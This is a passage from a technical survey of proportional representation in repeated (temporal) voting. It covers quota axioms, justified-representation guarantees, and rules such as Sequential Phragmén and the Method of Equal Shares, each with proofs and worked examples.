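Simple proportionality applies only to n rounds of identical ballots. Lackner proposed a general version, that each voter should win at least her quota rounded down, but no rule can always meet it, even offline. In the earlier example of four voters and two decisions, where each voter wants a different combination of yes and no, everyone has a quota of 1, but someone loses both rounds whatever the outcomes.

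Lackner and Maly therefore limit the requirement to closed groups, whose members always cast identical ballots and never approve an alternative that an outsider approves. Their ballots may change from round to round. After k rounds, the proportional share of a closed group with s of the n voters is ks/n wins. Lower quota requires that the group get at least this number rounded down, and upper quota requires that it get at most this number rounded up.

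Every win-based method fails both lower quota and upper quota. For lower quota, suppose four voters all disagree for three rounds, and voters 1, 2 and 3 win once each. In round 4, those three agree on an alternative. Under Perpetual PAV, their combined weight is 1.5 against voter 4's 1, so voter 4 loses again. She has won nothing after four rounds, although her quota is one win. For upper quota, suppose half the voters form a bloc and the others each want a different alternative. After the bloc wins round 1, it must lose round 2, because its quota for two rounds is one win. A win-based method can ensure this for blocs of every size only by giving voters no weight after one win, which the definition of a win-based method rules out.

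If ballots never change, Perpetual PAV meets lower quota, and Lackner and Maly show in their preprint that it is the only win-based method that does. In this case, it works exactly like the D'Hondt method for dividing parliamentary seats among parties, with each round counting as one seat. Perpetual Consensus corresponds to a seat-allocation method based on an electoral proposal by the philosopher Gottlob Frege.

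Perpetual Consensus satisfies upper quota for closed groups but not lower quota. An adaptation of Phragmén's sequential method satisfies lower quota but not upper quota. Lackner and Maly leave open whether any online rule satisfies both.

### Limiting the total number of losses

Under a dry-spell guarantee of 38 rounds, a voter can still lose 37 rounds for every win. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) ask whether an online rule can keep every voter's total number of losses small compared with the number of rounds. No online rule can do this if two voters never agree, because one of them loses at least half the time. They therefore assume a limit on how often small groups disagree.

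A group is in conflict in a round if there is no alternative that all its members approve. Let m be the largest number of alternatives in any round. The conflict number C is the largest number of rounds in which any one group of at most m voters is in conflict. Larger groups need no separate limit because, if one is in conflict in a round, we can pick for each alternative a member who does not approve it, and these members form a group of at most m voters that is also in conflict.

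With two alternatives, C limits how many times each pair of voters can clash, but the group can still disagree very often. A thousand voters form 499,500 pairs, so they could have that many disputed rounds without any pair clashing twice.

No rule can keep everyone's losses below C/m. If voter 1 rejects only alternative 1, voter 2 only alternative 2, and so on for C rounds, one of these m voters loses each round. So losses can be rare for everyone only if C is small compared with T. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient when m is fixed, apart from factors that grow logarithmically with n and C.

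Neither majority rule nor always helping the worst-off voter achieves this, even if no two voters clash more than once. Majority rule fails, for example, when one voter approves only pizza in every round, two voters who haven't done so before approve only curry, and everyone else approves both. Curry then wins every round by one vote, so the pizza lover always loses.

Perpetual Equality fails in the opposite way. In round 1, voter 1 approves only pizza, voter 2 approves only curry, and everyone else approves both. Suppose voter 2 loses. In round 2, she approves only pizza, and voters 3 onward approve only curry. The rule picks pizza because she is the only voter who has lost before, so everyone from voter 3 on loses. Voters 1 and 2 approve everything from then on, and the pattern repeats with voters 3 and 4. With as many voters as rounds, one voter loses in about half the rounds.

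### The exponential-weights rule

The rule that Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose falls between these two. Every voter starts with a weight of 1, which the rule multiplies by 1 + ε after each loss, for some small ε. It chooses the alternative whose opponents have the smallest total weight. The idea comes from a standard machine-learning method for combining the predictions of several experts, which also adjusts their weights after mistakes. With a suitable ε, every voter's number of losses is at most on the order of

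T^(m/(m+1)) · (C · m · ln n)^(1/(m+1))

For two alternatives, the bound grows like T^(2/3). The proof compares one voter's weight with everyone's combined weight:

1. Let δₜ be the share of the total weight held by opponents of the winner in round t. The total weight grows by a factor of 1 + εδₜ.
2. A voter with D losses has a weight of (1 + ε)^D, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms, D is at most on the order of (ln n)/ε plus the sum of all δₜ.
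3. Draw one voter at random for each alternative, with probabilities proportional to weight. Opponents of every alternative hold at least a share δₜ, so with m alternatives the chance that each voter drawn rejects her assigned alternative is at least δₜ^m. Whenever this happens, the voters drawn are in conflict.
4. Any such combination of voters can be in conflict at most C times. If weights never changed, the sum of δₜ^m over all rounds would therefore be at most C.
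5. Weights do change, but slowly. Over about 1/(mε) rounds, the probability of drawing any given combination changes by at most a constant factor. Splitting the series into blocks of this length shows that the sum of δₜ^m is at most on the order of mεCT.
6. The sum of the δₜ themselves is then at most on the order of T(mCε)^(1/m). A larger ε increases this term and reduces (ln n)/ε, and setting the two equal gives the bound.

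This calculation uses T and C to choose ε, but the rule does not require either value in advance. It can start with an estimate of 1 for C, then double the estimate and restart whenever someone's losses exceed the bound for the current estimate. The same method works for T, and the restarts increase the bound only by a constant factor.

For a fixed ε, this is a loss-based weighted approval method, because the alternative whose opponents have the least total weight is also the one whose supporters have the most. Lackner and Maly's results imply that it cannot satisfy simple proportionality or have a dry-spell guarantee. Suppose five of eight friends always want pizza, three always want curry, and ε is 0.1. Pizza wins the first six rounds, then the two alternate forever. An even split minimises the losses of the worst-off voter, but proportionality would give pizza five rounds out of eight.

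### The optimal exponent

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that some online strategy limits every voter's losses to

T^(1 − 1/m) · C^(1/m)

times a power of (ln n · ln C). For two alternatives this is √(CT) apart from the logarithms. With a million rounds and C = 1, the main term is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the exponential-weights rule. The advantage of a small C shrinks as the number of alternatives grows, since with ten alternatives even the better bound grows like T^0.9.

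The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest description of an object. Suppose every opponent of the winner could identify the round with fewer than ℓ additional bits, given her own identity. There are fewer than 2^ℓ such descriptions, so nobody can lose more than 2^ℓ rounds. Picking out one of T rounds takes about log₂ T bits. Someone who knows a whole group of m voters in conflict needs only about log₂ C, because that group is in conflict at most C times. An inequality that combines these facts shows that a suitable winner always exists once ℓ exceeds about

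((m − 1) log₂ T + log₂ C) / m

and 2^ℓ is then the bound above. The argument does not produce a practical rule. A computer could find the strategy by working through every possible course of the voting, which takes exponential time. Kozachinskiy and colleagues do not know whether the exponential-weights rule or any other efficient rule achieves the better exponent. In 2026 Borodin and Lueger knew of no other earlier work on how guarantees in temporal voting behave as the number of rounds grows.

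No rule can improve on the exponent 1 − 1/m. Take two alternatives, 100 rounds and 20 voters, split into two teams of ten. Each round involves a different pair of voters, one from each team. The member from team 1 rejects alternative 1, the member from team 2 rejects alternative 2, and everyone else approves both. No pair clashes twice, so C is 1. One of the alternatives wins at least 50 rounds, and each of those wins is a loss for someone on the team of ten that rejects it. So at least one voter loses five or more of the only ten rounds in which she objected to an alternative. In general, with m teams of M voters and T = M^m rounds, some voter has at least T^(1 − 1/m)/m losses.

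These ballots don't depend on the rule's choices, so the lower bound also applies to offline rules. Knowing all the ballots in advance therefore improves the worst-case guarantee, in terms of T and C, by at most logarithmic factors. It can still help on a particular series, as with the public projects mentioned earlier, where online rules can do much worse than the best plan in hindsight.

The example needs more voters as the series gets longer. A fixed group can dispute at most C · n^m rounds, and a rule can satisfy everyone in the rest. If ten friends choose between two restaurants and no pair disagrees more than once, they have at most 45 disputed dinners, however often they meet.

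## Fair shares for groups, and an online rule that delivers them

A guarantee that gives each voter one nth of what she would get as dictator does not protect a minority in proportion to its size. Suppose 100 people vote on 100 dinners, and 60 of them always want pizza while 40 always want curry. Each person's proportional share is one dinner. Ninety-nine pizza dinners and one curry dinner meet that share for everyone, because the single curry dinner counts for all 40 curry lovers. Limiting dry spells helps little, since Perpetual Reset's guarantee of 2n − 2 rounds still permits just one curry dinner in every 198.

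The curry lovers should get 40 dinners, in proportion to their numbers. Lower quota requires this, but only for closed groups. If one pizza lover also approves curry on a single evening, the curry group is no longer closed, and lower quota guarantees it no dinners. Justified representation covers every set of voters who agree often enough, closed or not. These sets can overlap, and nobody has to name them in advance.

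### What a group is entitled to

A group S agrees in a round if there is an alternative that all its members approve. The members may approve other alternatives as well, and the shared one may change from round to round. If S contains |S| of the n voters and agrees in k rounds, its entitlement is

ℓ = k|S|/n, rounded down

A quarter of the voters who agree in twelve rounds are thus entitled to three. There are three ways to say what a group with an entitlement of at least 1 must receive:

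- **Justified representation (JR):** some member approves at least one winner.
- **Proportional justified representation (PJR):** in at least ℓ rounds, some member approves the winner. It can be a different member each time.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR):** at least one member approves ℓ or more winners herself.

EJR implies PJR, and PJR implies JR. The weak forms (weak JR, weak PJR and weak EJR) apply the same requirements only to groups that agree in all T rounds (k = T). In every version, the winners that please a group may come in any round, including rounds in which its members disagree.

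A single voter also counts as a group. If she approves something in k rounds, PJR guarantees her at least k/n wins, rounded down, which is her RRS. It also guarantees her Prop1, because either she has won every round in which she approves something or one more win would take her above k/n. For approval ballots, PJR therefore implies both individual guarantees that no online rule can meet for arbitrary numerical valuations.

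The PJR formula multiplies a group's share of the voters by the number of rounds in which it agrees. A more generous version would give ℓ wins to any group with at least ℓn/T members that agrees in just ℓ rounds. Chandak and colleagues show that even offline rules cannot always satisfy this version. For example, six friends choose restaurants for three dinners. On the first evening, every pair of friends has a restaurant that only those two approve. On each of the other two evenings, each friend approves a different restaurant. Each pair is a third of the group and agrees once, so the generous version would entitle it to a win. But the three winners please at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 people, so at least two friends get no win, and they form one of the pairs. PJR entitles each pair to only 1 × 2/6 of a win, which rounds down to zero, so it avoids this problem.

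### PJR and EJR compared

An example from Chandak and colleagues with four voters and eight rounds separates PJR from EJR:

| | Rounds 1 to 6 | Rounds 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on a in all eight rounds, so their entitlement is 8 × 2/4 = 4. Voters 3 and 4 agree on d in six rounds, so theirs is 6 × 2/4 = 3. The series b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f satisfies PJR. Voter 1 approves the first two winners and voter 2 the next two, so together they have the four wins that PJR requires. But each of them has only two wins, and EJR requires at least one of them to have four.

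The series d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a satisfies EJR and gives every voter four wins. Voters 3 and 4 also gain, since they had three wins each before. A series can therefore satisfy PJR even when another series is better for every voter.

EJR directly guarantees wins to only one member of a group, but it also protects most of the others because it applies again to the rest of the group. Suppose six of ten voters agree in all ten rounds. One of them must have at least six wins. The other five also agree in every round, so one of them must have at least five, and so on down to one win for the last voter. The six voters average at least 3.5 wins, whereas under PJR they could have just one win each, in six different rounds. Still, Borodin and Lueger point out that EJR can leave a member with a single win even if her group agrees in a very large number of rounds.

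Giving every member ℓ wins is not always possible. For example, suppose six friends again share three dinners, but now they form two trios and their ballots never change. Within each trio, every pair shares a restaurant that nobody else approves. Each pair is entitled to 3 × 2/6 = 1 win, and everyone belongs to some pair, so everyone would need a win. Each restaurant satisfies at most two people, both from the same trio, so each trio would need two dinners, for a total of four when only three are available.

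### Origins and changing names

These guarantees come from committee elections, in which voters fill a fixed number of seats at once. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2017) introduced JR and EJR for that setting, and Sánchez-Fernández and co-authors added PJR the same year.

Bulteau and co-authors first applied the idea to a series of decisions in *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting* (2021). They defined versions of JR and PJR for ballots that stay the same and for ballots that change, and proved that every input has a series that satisfies them. They could find such a series in polynomial time for JR, but their method for PJR took exponential time, and they conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm could find even a weak PJR series. Chandak and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an online rule that satisfies full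 PJR. They also introduced EJR and weak EJR for series of decisions.

The names have changed along the way:

| Name used here | Bulteau and co-authors, 2021 | Chandak and colleagues, 2024 | Chandak and colleagues, from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR | all periods intersection PJR | PJR | Weak PJR |
| PJR | some periods intersection PJR | Strong PJR | PJR |
| Weak EJR | – | EJR | Weak EJR |
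| EJR | – | Strong EJR | EJR |

Chandak and colleagues renamed their axioms because other researchers working on the model asked them to. In a paper that uses the older names, a rule said to satisfy "EJR" may therefore protect only groups that agree in every round.

### A simple online rule for JR

JR alone is easy to achieve online. In each round, a rule that Borodin and Lueger call GreedyJR picks the alternative approved by the most voters who have not yet won. The rule closely resembles an algorithm by Bulteau and co-authors.

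Suppose a group of s voters agrees in k rounds, with ks ≥ n, but none of its members ever wins. In each of those rounds, all s members were still without a win and had an alternative in common, so the chosen alternative must have pleased at least s voters who had not won before. Over the k rounds, that makes at least ks ≥ n different voters outside the group. This is impossible, because there are only n voters in total, including the group.

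GreedyJR does nothing for a voter after her first win. In the example with 60 pizza lovers and 40 curry lovers, pizza wins the first dinner and curry the second. Everyone has then won once, all alternatives tie, and pizza may win the other 98 dinners.

### Sequential Phragmén

To satisfy PJR, a rule must account for a group's size as well as its earlier wins. Chandak and colleagues use a version of a rule that the mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for elections to the Swedish parliament. Lackner and Maly adapted it to repeated decisions and called it Perpetual Phragmén. Chandak and colleagues call it Sequential Phragmén.

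Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule divides among voters who approve the winner. Voter i has a load xᵢ, which starts at zero. In every round, the rule calculates a level for each alternative c:

s(c) = the minimum of (1 + the sum of xᵢ over G) / |G|, over all nonempty groups G of voters who approve c

The level s(c) can be pictured with a column for each supporter of c, as high as her current load. One unit of water poured over the columns settles above the lowest ones, and s(c) is the height of its surface. Suppose c has four supporters with loads of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The water covers the first three columns and reaches a height of (1 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.53, which is below the top of the fourth.

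The alternative c with the lowest level s(c) wins. The rule then raises the load of each supporter of c who is below s(c) to that level and leaves all other loads unchanged. A supporter whose load was already at or above s(c) therefore takes on no extra load for the win. The rule runs in polynomial time, because finding an alternative's level only requires sorting its supporters by load and checking how many of the lowest loads fall below the level.

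Suppose there are three voters and three rounds, voters 1 and 2 always approve only a, and voter 3 always approves only b:

| Round | Loads before the round | s(a) | s(b) | Winner | Loads after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | a | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1 | a, by tie-break | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 3/2 | 1 | b | 1, 1, 1 |

If the tie in round 2 goes to b, the loads become 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and a wins round 3 with a level of 1 against b's 2. Either way, a wins twice and b once, which matches the two groups' entitlements. All three loads are then equal, so the pattern repeats from round 4.

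Unlike a count of her wins, a voter's load depends on how many others shared each win. This matters in the earlier example, where Perpetual PAV violates lower quota by letting voter 4 lose all four rounds. She is a group of one that agrees in every round, so the result violates even weak JR. Under Sequential Phragmén, each of the other three voters takes on a full unit of load for her win in the first three rounds. In round 4, the alternative they share has a level of (1 + 3)/3 = 4/3 and voter 4's has a lower level of 1, so voter 4 wins.

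### Proof that Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR

Chandak and colleagues prove PJR by contradiction. They assume that a group of s voters agrees in k rounds and has an entitlement of ℓ ≥ 1, but that at most ℓ − 1 rounds have a winner approved by at least one member.

1. The group's total load never exceeds ℓ − 1. Its members receive load only when one of them approves the winner, and each round creates only one unit.
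2. In any round in which the group agrees, its members could share the load of their common alternative. The level of that alternative is at most (1 + ℓ − 1)/s = ℓ/s. The winner has the lowest level of all, so its level is also at most ℓ/s.
3. Call a round bad if the group agrees but no member approves the winner. There are at least k − (ℓ − 1) bad rounds, and each places a full unit of load on voters outside the group.
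4. Take any outsider who receives load in bad rounds. Immediately after the last time this happens, her load equals the winner's level, which is at most ℓ/s. Loads never fall, so she cannot have received more than ℓ/s in all the bad rounds together.
5. There are n − s outsiders, so together they received at most (n − s)ℓ/s = nℓ/s − ℓ in bad rounds. Since ℓ is at most ks/n, this is no more than k − ℓ.
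6. But the bad rounds created at least k − ℓ + 1 units of load, which is a contradiction.

For example, suppose 30 of 100 voters agree in ten rounds but get only two wins instead of three. At least eight rounds are then bad, and they create eight units of load. No outsider can take more than 3/30 = 0.1 of a unit in those rounds, so the 70 outsiders together can take at most seven units.

The proof doesn't use the horizon or any information about later ballots. It puts no condition on when the group agrees or on how its members vote in other rounds, and it allows empty ballots. Because the rule is online, PJR also holds after every round, so a group that has agreed in k rounds so far already has its k|S|/n wins, rounded down. In 2026, Borodin and Lueger described the rule as the only known online rule that satisfies PJR. It is not Pareto optimal, and it is the online rule that wastes wins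 in the earlier example with seven voters.

The rule never has to search for groups that agree, which matters because 30 voters already form more than a billion groups. Checking a finished series is much harder than producing one with this rule. In *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025), Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh prove that checking whether a given series satisfies a guarantee is coNP-complete for each of the six, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. The only exception they found is weak JR with two alternatives per round.

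Step 2 of the proof depends on the rule choosing the alternative with the lowest level. Lackner and Maly had already shown that the rule has a property called perpetual priceability. Under this property, every voter has the same budget, each decision costs one unit, and voters pay only for winners they approve. The budget must also stay as small as possible at every stage. Chandak and colleagues prove that perpetual priceability implies weak PJR but not JR.

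Their counterexample has six voters and four rounds. In round 1, all six want different things. In the other three rounds, voters 1, 2 and 3 want g, and voters 4, 5 and 6 want h. Suppose voter 1's choice wins round 1 and h wins the rest. Voter 1 pays one unit for round 1, and voters 4, 5 and 6 each pay a third of a unit in each later round, or one unit in total. A budget of one unit per voter is therefore enough for all four rounds, and round 1 alone already required that much. But voters 2 and 3 agree in three rounds, which entitles them to 3 × 2/6 = 1 win, and they get none.

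If voter 1 wins the tie in round 1, Sequential Phragmén chooses h, g and h in rounds 2, 3 and 4. Choosing h in round 2 raises its supporters' loads to 1/3, and choosing it again in round 3 would raise them to 2/3. Choosing g instead would raise the loads of voters 2 and 3 only to 1/2, so g wins round 3.

### Why it fails weak EJR

Because PJR counts any member's approval as a success for the whole group, a group can meet its PJR guarantee while every member falls short of ℓ wins. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters and ten rounds in which this happens under Sequential Phragmén:

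| Voters | Ballot in every round | Wins for each voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b | 10 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | a, c | 5 |
| 8, 9 | b, c | 5 |
| 10 | b | 5 |

In round 1, a has seven supporters and a level of 1/7, while b and c each have six supporters and a level of 1/6. So a wins, and voters 1 to 7 each take a load of 1/7. In round 2, the levels are about 0.286 for a, 0.238 for b and 0.262 for c, so b wins. After that, a and b keep taking turns until the end. The level of c is never the lowest, but it always stays within 0.024 of the winner's.

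Voters 4 to 9 all approve c in every round. They make up six of the ten voters, so weak EJR requires at least one of them to have six wins, but each has only five. PJR holds easily, because in every round at least one of them approves the winner.

The rule balances loads, but voters with equal loads can have very different numbers of wins. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve both a and b, so they share the load in every round and keep the load for choosing either alternative slightly below the load for choosing c. Voters 1 and 10 both finish with a load of about 1.05, but voter 1 has ten wins and voter 10 has only five.

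The failure is small here, since replacing b with a in just one round would give voters 4 to 7 six wins each and satisfy weak EJR. It is also due to this particular rule, as Chandak and colleagues note that another known online method satisfies EJR when ballots never change, as in this example.

### Whether any online rule satisfies weak EJR

Even semi-online rules cannot guarantee full EJR, but nobody has proved the same for weak EJR. In 2026, Borodin and Lueger still listed whether an online rule can guarantee weak EJR as an open question. Chandak and colleagues show that a positive answer would also solve a major open problem about committee elections.

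An online rule can be used to elect a committee. In round 1, the alternatives are all the candidates. The winner takes the first seat, the remaining candidates compete in round 2, and so on. The first k winners form the committee of size k, so a larger committee keeps all the members of a smaller one. This property is called committee monotonicity.

Suppose the online rule satisfies weak EJR, and a group large enough to deserve ℓ of the k seats jointly approves at least ℓ candidates. If every member approved at most ℓ − 1 of the winners, at least one of the jointly approved candidates would not have won a seat. That candidate was available in all k rounds, so the group agreed in every round. Weak EJR then requires some member to approve at least ℓ winners, a contradiction. The committee rule would thus satisfy both EJR and committee monotonicity, and nobody knows whether any rule does.

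The argument applies only to rules that do not use the number of rounds, because the same sequence of winners has to provide a fair committee of every size. It does not apply to the Method of Equal Shares, a semi-online rule that satisfies weak EJR and uses the number of rounds to set a price for each decision.

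## What knowing the number of rounds adds

If the number of rounds, T, is known in advance, a rule can divide influence over the whole series among the voters before the first vote. The Method of Equal Shares does this with imaginary money. Each of the n voters starts with a budget of 1 and each decision costs n/T, so together they have exactly enough for T decisions. Peters and Skowron introduced the rule for committee elections in 2020, and Chandak and colleagues later adapted it to repeated decisions. Participatory budgeting programmes, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, also use a version of it.

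### How voters pay for decisions

Only voters who approve an alternative can pay for it. Let bᵢ be voter i's remaining budget. An alternative is affordable at a maximum payment of ρ if

the sum of min(bᵢ, ρ) over all its supporters i ≥ n/T

The alternative that is affordable at the lowest ρ wins the round. Each of its supporters pays ρ, or whatever she has left if that is less. Suppose a round costs 0.9 and an alternative has three supporters with budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest possible ρ is 0.4, because the first supporter can pay only 0.1 and the other two must pay 0.4 each.

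If no alternative is affordable, the method stops, and another rule has to decide the remaining rounds. Sequential Phragmén is a common choice.

Sequential Phragmén compares the total loads voters have built up, whereas the Method of Equal Shares compares only what they would pay for the current round. This matters in the earlier example where Sequential Phragmén fails weak EJR. Ten voters decide ten rounds, so each round costs 1. Voters 1 to 7 approve a and would pay 1/7 each, while b and c each have six supporters, who would pay 1/6 each. So a wins the first seven rounds, which uses up the budgets of voters 1 to 7. Voters 8, 9 and 10 still have their full budgets and can buy b for 1/3 each, so b wins the last three rounds. Weak EJR requires at least one of c's six supporters to have six or more wins, and voters 4 to 7, who all support c, have seven each.

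### Where the horizon enters

The rule uses the horizon only to set the price, but the price determines when each group runs out of money. Suppose six of ten friends always want pizza and four always want curry:

| | Horizon of 5 rounds | Horizon of 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a round | 2 | 1 |
| Payment per pizza lover | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Payment per curry lover | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Winners | pizza 3 times, then curry twice | pizza 6 times, then curry 4 times |

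The ballots and winners of the first three rounds are the same in both cases, but curry wins round 4 if there are 5 rounds in total, and pizza wins it if there are 10. No online rule could make both choices.

Both series are proportional at the end, but the longer one is very unfair if the friends stop early. After five of the ten planned dinners, the curry lovers have had none, although five rounds entitle them to two. Underestimating the number of dinners is safer, because if the friends plan five and then continue, the curry lovers have already had two, and the rule that takes over can only add to that.

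If voters received their budgets in instalments, the rule would not need to know the number of rounds, but voters could buy less in early rounds. Suppose each of n voters received 1/n of the price of a decision each round. In round 1, the whole group would have just enough for one decision, so it could afford only a unanimously approved alternative. Giving voters their full budgets at the start lets a smaller group spend in early rounds what it would otherwise receive later.

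### Proof that the rule satisfies weak EJR

Chandak and colleagues prove weak EJR by contradiction. They assume that a group of s voters agrees in every round and has an entitlement of ℓ ≥ 1, but that no member has more than ℓ − 1 wins. Let p = n/T be the price of a round. The entitlement means that s ≥ ℓp, so if the group shares the price equally, each member pays p/s ≤ 1/ℓ.

1. At least one member ends with less than p/s. If the method decides all T rounds, it collects T · p = n, which is all the money there is, so everyone ends with nothing. If it stops early, the group cannot afford its common alternative in that round, so at least one member has less than p/s.
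2. This member has therefore spent more than 1 − 1/ℓ. If ℓ = 1, she has spent something and must have at least one win, which contradicts the assumption.
3. If ℓ is 2 or more, she spent more than (ℓ − 1)/ℓ on at most ℓ − 1 wins. She must have paid more than 1/ℓ for at least one of them.
4. Take the earliest round in which any member pays more than 1/ℓ. Until then, each member has paid at most 1/ℓ for each of at most ℓ − 1 wins, so each still has at least 1/ℓ.
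5. The group could thus have bought its common alternative in that round for at most 1/ℓ each. The method always picks the alternative with the lowest maximum payment, so it would not have picked one for which a member pays more.

In the example with ten voters, if each of the six supporters of c had only five wins, one of them would have paid more than 1/6 for a single win, even though all six could have bought c in that round for 1/6 each.

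The proof uses the group's agreement in two rounds, the one in which the method stops and the one in which a member first pays more than 1/ℓ. Nobody knows in advance which rounds these will be, so the proof covers only groups that agree in every round.

### A group that stops agreeing

Chandak and colleagues show with eight voters and sixteen rounds that the method fails full EJR:

| Rounds | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voters 4 to 8 |
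|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | a | a | a | b |
| 11 to 16 | c | d | e | b |

Each round costs 8/16 = 0.5. In round 1, the three supporters of a would each pay 1/6, and the five supporters of b would each pay 1/10. So b wins, and it keeps winning through round 10, when its supporters have spent everything.

Voters 1, 2 and 3 still have their full budgets, but they no longer agree on anything. Each must pay the full 0.5 for her own alternative, so each gets two of the last six rounds. Together they are entitled to 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 rounds, rounded down to 3, so EJR requires at least one of them to have three wins.

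If the three voters had continued to agree on a, they would have lost nothing by choosing b first. They would have bought a in all six remaining rounds for 1/6 each and ended with six wins apiece. The method in effect treats unspent money as if it will keep its value, but that value depends on how many others will want the same thing later.

The result is also inefficient. If a had won three of the first ten rounds and b had won all thirteen remaining rounds, voters 1 to 3 would each have had three wins instead of two, and voters 4 to 8 would each have had thirteen instead of ten. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh have proved that no semi-online rule satisfies EJR on every input, though a different one might do better on this input.

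### Money that nobody can spend

In the example with eight voters, the three voters find something to buy, but when a group cannot spend any of its money, the method can fail PJR and even JR. Chandak and colleagues give an example with three voters and six rounds. Voter 1 approves a in the first three rounds and nothing after that, while voters 2 and 3 approve b throughout.

Each round again costs 0.5. Voters 2 and 3 can buy b for 0.25 each, whereas voter 1 would have to pay 0.5 for a, so b wins the first four rounds. Voters 2 and 3 then have no money left. Voter 1 still has her full budget but nothing to spend it on, because b is the only alternative in the last two rounds, so the method stops. As a group of one, voter 1 agrees in three rounds, which entitles her to 3 × 1/3 = 1 win, but she gets none. The method therefore does not guarantee a voter her round-robin share either.

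The example depends on empty ballots, but the same thing can happen without them. In another example from the same paper, 100 voters decide ten rounds at a price of 10 each:

| | Rounds 1 to 7 | Rounds 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 to 70 | a | c |
| Voters 71 to 100 | b | each approves a different alternative |

Each of the 70 voters who support a pays 1/7 in each of the first seven rounds and then has nothing left. The other 30 voters still have 30 units, enough for three rounds, but each of their alternatives now has a single supporter with a budget of 1. The method stops, and most ways of completing the series choose c three times. The 30 voters then get no wins, although they agreed in seven rounds and are entitled to two.

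Chandak and colleagues leave open whether some other completion could always satisfy PJR when there are no empty ballots. This example shows that none can. The last three winners can please at most three of the 30 voters, so at least 27 end with no wins. These 27 agreed in seven rounds, which gives them a claim to 7 × 27/100 = 1.89 wins, or one after rounding down. Every completion therefore violates JR, and so PJR.

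### PJR when the method decides every round

Chandak and colleagues prove that the Method of Equal Shares satisfies PJR whenever it decides all T rounds itself. In that case it collects T · n/T = n, so every voter has spent her entire budget. A group of s voters has then paid s in total. Its members pay only for winners they approve, and they pay at most n/T in any one round. So in at least

s / (n/T) = sT/n

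rounds, some member approves the winner.

This guarantee is stronger than PJR because it does not depend on how often the group agrees. Any quarter of the voters approve at least a quarter of the winners between them, and a single voter gets at least T/n wins. In the example with eight voters, where the method decides every round, voters 1 to 3 are guaranteed at least two wins each and at least six between them, while PJR would require only three between them. They get exactly two each and six between them.

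But a group cannot tell in advance whether the method will decide every round, since this depends on future ballots. The semi-online rule thus satisfies weak EJR, which Sequential Phragmén does not, but lacks Sequential Phragmén's unconditional guarantee of PJR. Among the rules that Chandak and colleagues list as the best known, only an offline one satisfies both.

An offline version of the Method of Equal Shares, in which all ballots are known in advance, still satisfies weak EJR but fails PJR and EJR. This version chooses which round to decide next, and always takes the round in which some alternative has the lowest maximum payment. In the example with eight voters, b costs its supporters 1/10 each in all sixteen rounds. If the method breaks ties in favour of later rounds, b wins rounds 7 to 16 and a wins the first six, so voters 1 to 3 get six wins each. If it breaks ties in favour of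 earlier rounds, b wins the first ten and the result is the same as before. The method's comparison of payments does not take into account that the three voters will stop agreeing, even though the ballots show this.

### Weak EJR without a known horizon

An online rule can guarantee a fraction of weak EJR by restarting the Method of Equal Shares on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, since the length of each block is known when it begins. A group of s of the n voters that has agreed in all t rounds so far has also agreed throughout the last completed block, which contains more than a quarter of those rounds. Some member therefore has at least a quarter of st/n wins, rounded down. After 100 rounds, the last completed block has 32 rounds, so if 40 of 100 voters have always agreed, at least one of them has 12 wins, whereas weak EJR would require 40. The guarantees for separate blocks cannot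 be added together, because a different member may get the wins in each block.

No one yet knows whether an online rule can satisfy weak EJR exactly. The difficulty comes from ballots that approve several alternatives. If every voter approves exactly one alternative per round, a group that always agrees casts identical ballots, so all its members approve any winner that one of them approves. Weak PJR and weak EJR are then equivalent, and Sequential Phragmén, an online rule, satisfies both.

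The Method of Equal Shares achieves weak EJR without knowing the later ballots. A known online method achieves it without knowing the number of rounds, provided that ballots never change and alternatives can win repeatedly. It is not known whether any rule can achieve weak EJR without knowing either the later ballots or the number of rounds.

Committee elections are harder in one respect, because each candidate can win only one seat. By the reduction described earlier, an online rule for weak EJR would give a committee rule that satisfies both EJR and committee monotonicity. The Method of Equal Shares does not provide such a rule. Suppose six of ten voters approve six candidates and the other four approve four different ones. If the method fills ten seats, the majority's candidates take the first six, so stopping after five would leave the minority with none. Rerunning it for five seats gives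 a fair split of three to two but changes the price of a seat. In general, a new price can change who wins, so a larger committee may not keep all the members of a smaller one.

*Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for rules that use a quota, the number of supporters a candidate needs for a seat. The quota depends on the size of the committee, so adding a seat can change the winners unpredictably. In a well-known case of this kind, the chief clerk of the US census office noticed in 1880 that Alabama would get eight seats in a chamber of 299 but only seven in a chamber of 300.

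Committee monotonicity matters when the final number of winners is uncertain. Aziz and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who lets students vote on the topics of a course. She expects to cover six but may have time for seven or eight, and by then she will have taught the first six. Any group that uses an online rule is in the same position, since it cannot take back earlier decisions when the series turns out to be longer than expected.

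According to Aziz and colleagues, PJR is the strongest proportionality guarantee known to be compatible with committee monotonicity for approval ballots. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) calls the compatibility of EJR with committee monotonicity a major open problem. No later work appears to have settled that problem or whether an online rule can satisfy weak EJR.

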